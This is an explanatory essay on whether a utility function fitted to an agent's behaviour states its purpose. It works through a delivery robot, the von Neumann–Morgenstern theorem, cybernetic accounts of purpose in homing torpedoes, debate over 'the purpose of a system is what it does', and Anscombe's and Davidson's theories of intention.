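# Behaviour and purpose: whether a utility function can explain what an artificial agent is trying to do

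## Describing, explaining and justifying behaviour, and what a utility function is

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they may not know what their choices will lead to. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns numbers to the possible results of a choice so that options the agent prefers have higher numbers on average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they traced some old problems of economics to attempts at an "exact description" of how the individual tries to get as much utility as possible.

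A description of behaviour records what somebody does, whereas calling the behaviour an endeavour also says what the person is trying to achieve. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, people who study AI systems disagree over whether a utility function summarises an agent's choices or states the purpose behind them. Even using the word "agent" can prejudge the question. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it for something capable of deliberation, usually a person. In a looser sense, an agent is anything that acts, including a machine, whether or not it has purposes.

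### A robot at a junction

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the front desk of an office building to the mail room and can take either of two corridors. The left corridor is shorter but crosses the lobby, where a crowd sometimes traps the robot until evening. The right corridor is longer but never gets crowded. The robot's charging dock is also in the left corridor. This morning the robot took the left corridor.

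"It turned left at 9.14, as it did on the forty trips before" is a record of a robot's behaviour, and a camera over the junction is enough to check it. "If there were a crowd in the lobby, it would turn right" is a prediction, since nobody has yet watched the robot meet a crowd. The prediction is still a claim about behaviour. Somebody could test it by filling the lobby with volunteers, and could predict the result correctly every time without knowing why the robot does what it does.

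"It turned left to get the parcel to the mail room quickly" is an explanation by purpose, meaning that it answers "why did it do that?" with the result the robot was acting for. So is "it turned left to reach the charging dock". Both explanations fit all forty-one trips. They predict different behaviour only on trips that have not happened, such as one after somebody has moved the dock to the other corridor. Even that trip would not give a clear result if the robot was after both things. Other explanations involve no purpose, for example that a worn bearing may be dragging the robot to the left.

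"It was right to turn left" is a justification, and it has two parts. The first is that the act suits the purpose. If the purpose is to deliver the parcel quickly, turning left was the better choice given what the robot could detect. The second is that the purpose is worth having. If the parcel contains stolen laptops, turning left may be a good way to deliver them even though delivering them is wrong.

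None of these claims implies the others. A robot that turned left to save time, even though its camera clearly showed a packed lobby, acted for a purpose but chose badly. A robot may also take the best route only because of a worn bearing, without acting for any purpose.

Philosophers draw much the same lines for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an act, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that explain the act. A finance minister may bring in a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, and then her own reason is also one that favours the tax. A corrupt minister may bring in the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The record is the same in both cases, and the tax may be just as good an idea; the difference lies in what she did it for. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that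 she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but she has been faithful, so the supposed fact he acts on cannot favour it. (Strictly, the encyclopedia's "motivating reasons" are considerations like the supposed infidelity. It does not count a person's goal as one. An explanation by purpose does name the goal.)

These claims get mixed up partly because decision theorists use the same apparatus for several of them. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. Suppose there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has utility 200, a year on a storm-damaged one 20, and a year at home 100. The expected utility of living on the boat is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying home. An onlooker who trusts those numbers can predict that she will go, explain afterwards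 why she went, and call the decision rational.

But the onlooker needs different evidence for each of these. To predict her choices, the onlooker needs only numbers that match them. To say what moved her, the onlooker needs numbers that represent something about her, such as how strongly she wants each result. To call her rational, the onlooker also needs an argument that rational people maximise averages of this kind. Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* therefore treats the descriptive, interpretive and normative uses of the theory as separate projects.

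Describing, explaining and justifying behaviour with a utility function mostly leaves open whether the purpose is worth having. Buchak links utility theory to David Hume's view that reason can find fault with someone's means but not with their ends. One can check whether preferences are consistent without looking at what they are for, but this doesn't show whether they are reasonable. Thoma notes that philosophers who think some ends are irrational in themselves will therefore find the theory incomplete at best. How much is missing depends on one's view of reasons. On a desire-based view, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go simply because Ronnie wants to dance, so once an act suits the purpose there is little left to justify. On a value-based view, the purpose must also be good.

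### Policies, outcomes, lotteries and preferences

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation or history it could meet. Two robots can follow different policies and still have identical records. For example, if one always turns left and the other turns left unless the lobby looks busy, their records will match as long as the lobby never looks busy.

An outcome is what results from a choice, described in as much detail as the theory requires. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that a description is incomplete if adding some further circumstance would make the agent like the outcome better. For the robot, three outcomes are enough. In A the parcel arrives within ten minutes, in B within the hour, and in C it does not arrive today.

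*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines a lottery as an assignment of a probability to each outcome, where no probability is negative and the probabilities add up to one. If the lobby is clear four days in five, turning left is a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Turning right is also a lottery, with a 100% chance of B.

The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries. Li takes one lottery that gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another that gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A 60% chance of playing the first and a 40% chance of playing the second gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is another lottery over the same outcomes. Under Li's definition, the two-stage gamble and the one-stage gamble are the same thing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* instead lists an agent's indifference between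 them as a separate assumption. This assumption may not hold for people, who may enjoy or dread the extra draw.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. It can be understood as a disposition to choose, so that "the robot prefers left" means the robot would go left if both corridors were open. It can also be understood as a state of mind, a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first view is popular among economists, while most philosophers and decision theorists hold the second.

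Preferences among guaranteed outcomes give only an order. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others concluded that numerical utility had no secure basis. If somebody chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Averages of such numbers can't be used to compare gambles. An even chance of utility 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order counts, we can replace 5 with 10, and then the second gamble averages 5 and looks better.

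### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern got round this by looking at preferences among lotteries as well. They asked what such preferences must be like for a utility function to fit them, and the answer comes as four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes one lottery at least as well as a second, and the second at least as well as a third, then it likes the first at least as well as the third.
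- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes one lottery at least as well as another, it still does after somebody mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

If preferences are read as choices, completeness follows almost automatically, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. If they are read as judgements, completeness is doubtful, because many people have no settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A can make all three trades and end up with A again but less money.

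Many people who say they would accept no chance of dying for ten dollars would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Their behaviour is consistent with continuity, although the axiom looks wrong when one outcome is death.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence. In a version with a hundred tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each case. Many of the same people now choose the gamble that pays $2,500. No utilities for the three sums of money fit both choices. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first choice requires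 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. So when the outcomes are just sums of money, not every chooser has a utility function.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and u represents the preferences if the agent likes one lottery at least as well as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. This one takes the probabilities as given; the statistician Leonard Savage later showed how to derive them from preferences as well.

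The proof derives utilities from preferences. Suppose the robot ranks A above B and B above C, and tests show that it is indifferent between the two corridors when the lobby has exactly a 70% chance of being clear. Then B for certain is as good to it as a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the gamble has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) must be 0.7. If the chance of a clear lobby rises to 80%, turning left has expected utility 0.8, compared with 0.7 for turning right, so the robot turns left; at 60%, it turns right.

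The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, then u(A) = 15, u(B) = 12 and u(C) = 5, and the gamble at 70% has expected utility 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, which is again equal to u(B). Turning left scores 13 at 80% and 11 at 60%, so the robot turns left and right just as before. The same holds for every lottery. Because the probabilities add up to one, each expected utility is also multiplied by 10 and raised by 5, so their order stays the same. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work, and the second half of the theorem is that no other changes to the utilities still fit the robot's choices. Squaring the original numbers keeps A above B above C but lowers u(B) to 0.49, so the robot should no longer be indifferent at 70%.

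The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. It makes no sense to ask how much utility the robot gathered last week, or to conclude from utilities of 12 and 5 that B is worth 2.4 times as much to it as C. Schwarz compares utility to temperature, where 20 degrees is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. The ratio between differences in utility does stay the same when the scale changes. The step from C up to B is seven-thirds the size of the step from B up to A on either utility scale, and that ratio describes how the robot treats risk.

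The theorem does not justify the robot's left turn, even if left had the higher expected utility. Buchak points out that "maximise expected utility" can mean either "given the utility function you have, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second amounts to obeying the axioms. The first is closer to saying that an act suits a purpose, and it presupposes a function that the agent has and might fail to maximise. If the figure 0.7 comes entirely from watching the robot, a left turn at 60% can show that the robot is inconsistent or that the figure was wrong, but not that the robot misjudged the way to its goal, since nobody has yet said what its goal is apart from what it chooses.

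### A short description of many choices

One can also read the theorem as a result about how short a full description of an agent's choices can be. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and no ties. If the choices follow no pattern, the description needs an entry for every pair, or N(N − 1)/2 entries. That is 45 entries for ten outcomes and 499,500 for a thousand. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the N outcomes is enough.

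If the agent satisfies the axioms, N numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to describe its choices between lotteries too. Even three outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, so no finite list of pairs could cover them, but we can work out which of any two lotteries the agent would choose by comparing the probability-weighted averages of its numbers. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the order of A, B and C and the single figure 0.7 determine the robot's preferences over every gamble on those outcomes.

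That simplifies things a great deal, whichever outcomes get the high numbers. A robot that did its best to make parcels arrive late could satisfy all four axioms. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example that nothing in the theory makes chocolate ice cream worth more than vanilla. If the description of an outcome can include everything the agent did along the way, any behaviour fits some utility function. Arbital also warns against thinking of utility as a further good that the agent is after. An agent that chooses chocolate ice cream is not using it to obtain utility, and it can behave consistently with a utility function without having one inside it.

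The delivery robot could easily be an agent of that sort. One engineer might write a program that stores the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0, estimates the state of the lobby, and computes two averages at each junction. Another might write a single line that turns the robot left if the chance of a clear lobby is above 70%. That line doesn't refer to parcels or the mail room. The two robots would always make the same choice at this junction, so the same three utilities describe them both.

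On the behavioural interpretation of decision theory, this is the right result, because preferences and utilities only redescribe choices. On the mentalist interpretation, they are real states of the agent that help to cause its choices, so the utilities may be true of one robot and false of the other. Does a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour also state the purpose of that behaviour? If the fit alone cannot settle this, what else would we need to know about the agent?

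## A target-seeking torpedo: purpose defined by observable behaviour

A year before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that an observer can tell whether something acts for a purpose by watching it, without assigning it utilities or looking inside. The idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The predictor had to forecast where a plane would be when a shell reached it. It was not a success, but the three scientists' essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

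In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) treat the object they study as a closed box. The observer records inputs, which are outside events that change the object, and outputs, which are changes the object makes in its surroundings. They leave the contents of the box to a separate kind of study. A cat and a torpedo have few parts in common, but they may belong to the same class if we classify them only by inputs and outputs.

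### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so they narrow the definition step by step.

They first classify behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, perhaps from a store it filled earlier. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. So is a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays in the air around it.

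Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal, in their sense, is a final condition that puts the object into a definite "correlation" with something else, either a thing or an event, in space or in time. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with a ship's hull.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change it while it is under way. When a frog strikes at a fly, the movement is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and then to the muscles. If the fly moves after the strike has begun, the frog misses. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, keeps correcting its course. They call behaviour that is corrected in this way "teleological", the traditional word for explanations that appeal to ends.

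Behaviour with feedback may also involve prediction. An amoeba follows a source to its current position, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to forecast one path, so its prediction is first-order. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target also has to forecast the stone's path, so that prediction is second-order, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. An engineer could build a torpedo of either type, one that always points at the ship or one that aims ahead of it.

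### Steering by error

Engineers use "feedback" for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output to it as input. Positive feedback adds to what the machine is already doing, while negative feedback opposes any departure from the goal.

Suppose a torpedo can detect the angle, called the error, between its heading and the direction of the noise from a ship's propellers. Once a second, the steering gear turns the torpedo towards the noise by k times the error, where k is a number chosen by the engineers. If the ship is far enough away for its direction to stay about the same, the error after each turn is (1 − k) times the previous error. With k = 0.5, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If the ship changes course, the error grows again, and the same rule reduces it.

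With k = 2.5, the torpedo turns too far. An error of 20 degrees to the right becomes 30 to the left, then 45 to the right, and the swings keep growing. With k = −0.5, it turns away from the noise, and the error grows from 20 to 30 to 45 degrees on the same side. The error shrinks toward zero only if k is between 0 and 2.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that follows a light and overcorrects until it misses. It reminded them of patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

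Feedback also removes an old puzzle about explaining things by their purpose. When a torpedo turns left in order to hit a ship, the present error turns the rudder, and that error depends on where the ship is now and on the torpedo's last turn. The explanation doesn't require a later event, the collision, to cause the turn, and the collision may never happen.

### A roulette wheel, a clock and a gun

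Rosenblueth and colleagues use three examples to reject the view that all machines are purposeful because somebody makes each of them for something. Casinos want a roulette wheel to have no tendency to stop in any particular place. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. Somebody can use a gun for a definite purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal isn't part of how the gun works. The torpedo is different because it steers itself towards a target, which is why they call its purpose "intrinsic".

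The gun is a problem for this classification, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a machine that somebody has set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light. A gun that somebody has aimed at a lamp seems to be such a machine. In both cases, the person who aimed it saw where the lamp was. Elsewhere they write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, with signals from the goal arriving at some point. The frog meets that condition because it sees the fly before it strikes, but the machine meets it only if we count the person who set it up. The clearest version of their proposal, and the one worth testing, therefore covers only things that correct their own errors.

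### Interpretation or fact

Rosenblueth and colleagues define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They concede that this definition is vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", but defend it because the concept is useful. Yet they also write that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact".

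They support the second claim by arguing that a person acting voluntarily selects a purpose, and the movements follow. Someone who decides to drink picks up the glass and brings it to the mouth without choosing which muscles to contract, or in what order. Physiologists can make a limb move by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, but this does not produce a voluntary action. According to the essay, this is because the electrode activates the output pathways without setting off a purpose.

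If that is right, two arm movements could look the same from outside even though only one had a purpose. The difference would lie in the brain, which a study of inputs and outputs leaves out. The essay also bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of our own voluntary activity, which an observer of inputs and outputs can't access either. Negative feedback makes the definition more precise but doesn't remove the problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone still has to interpret a final state as the purpose.

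One could reconcile the two claims by treating feedback as evidence of purpose. A person who keeps steering a glass towards their mouth however often we jog their elbow probably has the purpose of drinking, and that purpose is a state of their nervous system. But then similar behaviour in a torpedo is only a reason to ask whether it has a state of that kind. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted the stronger conclusion that the torpedo is purposeful because of how it behaves.

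### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), which appeared in the October issue of *Philosophy of Science* with a reply and his rejoinder. Some of his complaints concern wording. He observes that the essay does not define "correlation", and that a perfectly still object counts as behaving if other things move around it. The still object is a minor problem, since it supplies no energy and is therefore excluded at the essay's first division.

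Leaving "correlation" undefined is a bigger problem. Suppose a clock breaks at exactly midnight on 1 January. It has reached a final condition correlated with an event, the start of the year, so by the definition its behaviour was purposeful. The same goes for a weighted roulette wheel. Both examples are Taylor's, as Nahas reports in *Organisms as Agents* (2025), a thesis on the history of these ideas.

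The examples refute the definition as Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote it, but not the narrower version based on feedback. If we move the hands of the stopped clock to five past twelve, they stay there. The weighted wheel is less clear-cut. If the wheel stands upright, its weight swings back to the lowest point whenever somebody turns it away, which looks very much like correcting an error. The method was supposed to leave out mechanism, so we cannot dismiss this case by saying that gravity pulls the wheel directly, without a signal. The division by energy deals with the case better, because the hand that turned the wheel also supplied the energy for its return, which makes the wheel's behaviour passive.

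Taylor also raised the problem of searches for things that do not exist. In an example the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already discussed in 1918, someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and can go on hunting when there is no pin in the room. The search plainly has a purpose, even though there is no pin to send out signals or for the searcher to become correlated with.

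### The reply and the rejoinder

Rosenblueth and Wiener, who wrote the reply without Bigelow, complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their essay. They held to their main point, that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without speculation about what sort of thing is acting. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, reprints their example of a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver were a mechanism with suitable sensors rather than a human being.

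Whether the car has a driver makes no difference to the man on the road. If he jumps behind a tree, he needs to know whether the car will go round it, and the best guide is how the car responded to his earlier swerves. But someone who asks afterwards why the car was chasing him will want to know whether there was a driver. The driver may have hated him or mistaken him for somebody else. If there was only a mechanism, the next question is who installed it. The example shows that we can predict the car's behaviour without this information, but not that we can explain it.

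In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and had fairly rebuked him for not saying what he meant by purpose. He now said that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some result and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. When a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that people can know their purposes without observing their own behaviour.

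His account handles the missing pin easily, because one can want and believe in a pin that isn't there. An account based on behaviour could do as well if it stopped requiring the goal object to exist and asked what the searcher would do in other situations. The person looking for a pin would stop on finding a pin but not on finding a button. Perry suggested something similar when he compared the search to a lock, and finding a pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed. But in bad light the same person might stop at a splinter. To say that the search was still for a pin, and not for anything thin and shiny, we have to say that the person believed the splinter was a pin. One could try to describe that belief as further behaviour, such as throwing the splinter away once the light improves, but whether that can always be done is still in dispute.

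The missing-object objection therefore refutes the 1943 definition, which requires a correlation with a real thing, but not a behavioural account that also covers situations that have not arisen. Taylor's other objection still stands: it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate process without quietly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with a hole in a ship, a loud bang, a flat battery and a destroyed torpedo. Feedback rules out some of these as the goal, such as the flat battery, because the torpedo does not steer by them. But if ships are the only things making the noise it follows, feedback cannot establish whether its goal is to hit a ship or to reach the source of the noise.

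Taylor's alternative is to define purpose as a combination of desire and belief. Whether a torpedo has a purpose then depends on whether it has desires and beliefs. If these may be unconscious, we still need some way to tell that a torpedo has none.

### The designer's purpose and the torpedo's

Suppose the ship tows a noise-maker on a long cable, and the torpedo steers into the noise-maker. Its designers wanted to sink ships, so from their point of view it has failed, but its steering gear worked perfectly. A torpedo might even turn round and home in on the submarine that fired it, directly contrary to its designers' purpose.

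What the designers want and what the torpedo steers towards can also vary independently. A navy might order identical torpedoes to train its crews in dodging them. These would steer towards the same thing as before, though nobody wanted them to sink anything. An amoeba has no designer but still steers towards a source. Designers also make things that don't steer towards anything, such as clocks. One can learn what the designers wanted by reading the contract or asking them, but finding out what the torpedo steers towards requires varying the noise and the ship separately to see which it follows.

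Critics of cybernetics have denied that what the torpedo steers towards is a purpose. Nahas cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. On this view the torpedo only serves its makers. Nahas goes further and argues that every goal must originate in an agent, and that artefacts get theirs from living things. The training torpedoes show that the maker's purpose is separate from what the torpedo steers towards, but they do not show that the latter comes from the makers, since nobody gave the torpedo the goal of hitting a noise-maker.

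Perry offered a more useful test. He doubted that simple self-correction happens for the sake of its result, and thought we can speak of means and ends once an animal learns. If an animal tries one way of getting food, fails and tries another, something keeps it trying and also determines what counts as success. The torpedo has only one way of reducing its error, so if its rudder jams, it does not try steering with its propellers. There is no sharp line for how much of this flexibility a purpose requires, but an observer can check for it.

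### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The management consultant and cybernetician Stafford Beer turned the preference for behaviour over declared intentions into the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". A milder form is that there is no point in naming a purpose that the system constantly fails to achieve. Consultants often meet managers who defend a failing scheme by repeating what it is meant to accomplish, and Beer's slogan is a good answer to them. A mission statement is weak evidence of what an organisation is set up to do, and if people keep a scheme going for years knowing its results, we should ask whether some of them want those results.

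The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the dictum in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025). He argued that, taken literally, it implies that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that New York runs its buses in order to put four billion pounds of carbon dioxide into the air. He also objected that people quote it to prove that the police, who solve too few crimes, must exist to tolerate crime, but never to prove that airlines exist to transport people. Assistant Village Idiot (2025) reproduces this passage in *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does*.

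Side effects count against the dictum as a definition because "what it does" covers them and the purpose equally. A bus system carries passengers, but it also emits carbon dioxide and crushes ants. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide and whose network of pipes people sometimes use as a road for motorcycles. Both organisations move people and pollute, but we can easily tell that the bus system's purpose is transport and the department's is pollution.

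Alexander treats this mainly as a point about clear language, but the torpedo suggests a way to test it. If a bridge closes and passengers are stranded, the bus company puts on a diversion. If cleaner engines halve its emissions, it does not send out empty buses to make up the shortfall. The imaginary department would send out the empty buses and leave the passengers stranded. Each organisation corrects departures from one result and lets the other vary. Rosenblueth and colleagues' criterion can therefore separate purposes from side effects in cases where Beer's cannot, although both rely on behaviour.

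The dictum leaves no room for failure. If a system's purpose is whatever it does, then a torpedo that misses had the purpose of missing. Alexander's example is Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who supposes that its purpose is to keep them out will expect it to vet security staff and intercept messages, and will usually be right. Without that supposition, they would have no more reason to expect these activities than any others. But vetting and interception are also things the service does, so the example counts against inferring a purpose from final results, but not against inferring it from a wider range of behaviour.

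In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Reddy defends the dictum as a rule of thumb. He argues that goals belong to individuals, and that an institution's founders, leaders and staff may all have different ones, so it is often unclear whose goals could determine the institution's purpose. He would apply the dictum where bad results come from an institution's own incentives, as in a civil service that rewards caution, but not where the task is simply hard, as with curing cancer. This restriction is sensible, but to apply it we have to find out why the results are bad, so we can no longer infer the purpose from the results alone. Incentives can also produce results that nothing in the institution is directed towards. A bus company that pays drivers for punctuality may have more accidents, but if the number fell, nobody there would try to raise it again.

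Some commenters on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that Beer was only proposing a method in which an analyst treats the system as a closed box and ignores what people claim it is for. Alexander accepts this as a method for specialists, but thinks it throws away good evidence. When President Biden stopped the chipmaker Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China, the ban was consistent with wanting to slow down Chinese AI, hurt Nvidia's chief executive, or keep Chinese teenagers away from video games. An analyst who looked only at the ban would have to wait for further bans to distinguish these motives. Alexander points to quicker evidence, such as what Biden said the ban was for, who had lobbied for it, and what policymakers were thinking, which an outsider can learn from international relations journals.

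## A man pumping poisoned water: one action, several descriptions, and the reason for it

Unlike a torpedo, a person can tell us why he turned left. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built her account of purposeful action on such answers in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man pumping drinking water into a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects good men to take power once the people in the house are dead, and has explained this to the man at the pump.

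The man is moving his arm up and down, operating a pump, filling a cistern and poisoning a household. Some of his muscles are also contracting, his arm is casting a face-like shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. All these descriptions are true, and for Anscombe they describe a single action. Similarly, if a man saws a plank that belongs to Smith, sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, even if he doesn't know whose plank it is.

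We can't ask whether an action has a purpose without saying how we are describing it. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional under a description if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump" gives only a cause, and someone who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay that reprints the pump passage, applies the question to several descriptions of what the man is doing. For example, if we ask him why he is contracting certain muscles, he will reply that he didn't realise he was.

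Other answers form a series. He is moving his arm to operate the pump, operating the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household. Each answer redescribes the same action and gives the intention behind the previous description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, "because" joins these descriptions, not just "and". We can keep asking why until the answers concern the future. He is poisoning the household to bring good men to power, but he is not yet bringing them to power, and whether that happens depends on other people.

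The clicking isn't part of the series. The man may hear it, but he isn't pumping in order to make it, and he doesn't make it in order to do anything else.

In Anscombe's variation on the case, the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". His arm moves as before and the same people die. But his answer gives no reason for poisoning them, so he is not poisoning them intentionally. The series of descriptions under which his action is intentional stops at filling the cistern, or at earning his wages.

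This looks too easy, since anybody could disown a result by saying the right words, aloud or silently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe thought it absurd for a bomber to make civilian deaths "accidental" by privately directing his intention elsewhere. Her book contains a stricter test. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another cannot keep that intention while accepting that the second thing won't happen. If we told both men that somebody had cleaned the source, the conspirator could no longer be pumping in order to poison anyone. He would stop unless he had some other reason to pump, while the employee would carry on.

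The employee may still be guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Anscombe's *Intention* to her opposition in 1956 to an honorary degree for President Truman, some of whose defenders said that he had only signed a piece of paper. She held that killing innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, while giving a dying patient a painkiller that will also shorten their life need not be. But she added that causing deaths one foresees can also be murder if one is unscrupulous about them.

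### Davidson's "because"

Like Taylor, Anscombe thought that people know why they are acting without having to observe themselves. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that people deceive themselves about their reasons. Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) gives an example. Someone who poisons Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive made them do it.

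For Davidson, a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without acting for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight, and believes that exercise will help, may exercise only to please his doctor.

Suppose the employee at the pump hates the party chiefs and would be glad to see them dead, but is pumping only for his wages. He has every attitude and belief that would make poisoning them reasonable from his point of view. If explaining an action only meant fitting it into an intelligible pattern, his hatred would explain the pumping as well as his wages do. But only the wages caused him to pump. Davidson concluded that the reason someone acts for must be a cause of the action.

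Davidson acknowledged that his argument depends on the lack of a better account of "because". He also had to answer philosophers who thought that reasons couldn't be causes. Some argued that causes require general laws, and there is no law that people who want to lose weight will exercise. Davidson replied that we can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Others argued that a cause must be separate from its effect, whereas giving a reason only redescribes the action. But calling an injury a burn also redescribes it, and that description mentions the cause. These replies were persuasive, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again.

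On Davidson's account, a reason always justifies an action in a weak sense, because it shows what the agent saw in the action, even if that was very little. He imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who never thinks it would be worth doing, even when he gives in.

### The right cause in the wrong way

A person's reason for acting can cause the result they wanted without their having brought it about intentionally. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson discusses a gunman who shoots at a man and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman's reason caused the death, yet we hesitate to say that he killed the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. David Armstrong suggested that, for the killing to be intentional, the chain must roughly match the agent's plan, which here was to kill the man with the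 bullet.

That doesn't help when the deviation happens inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't choose to. If we require that they first cause him to want to loosen his hold, we still have to say how they must cause that want, and how the want must cause the movement. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a desire and a belief to cause an action.

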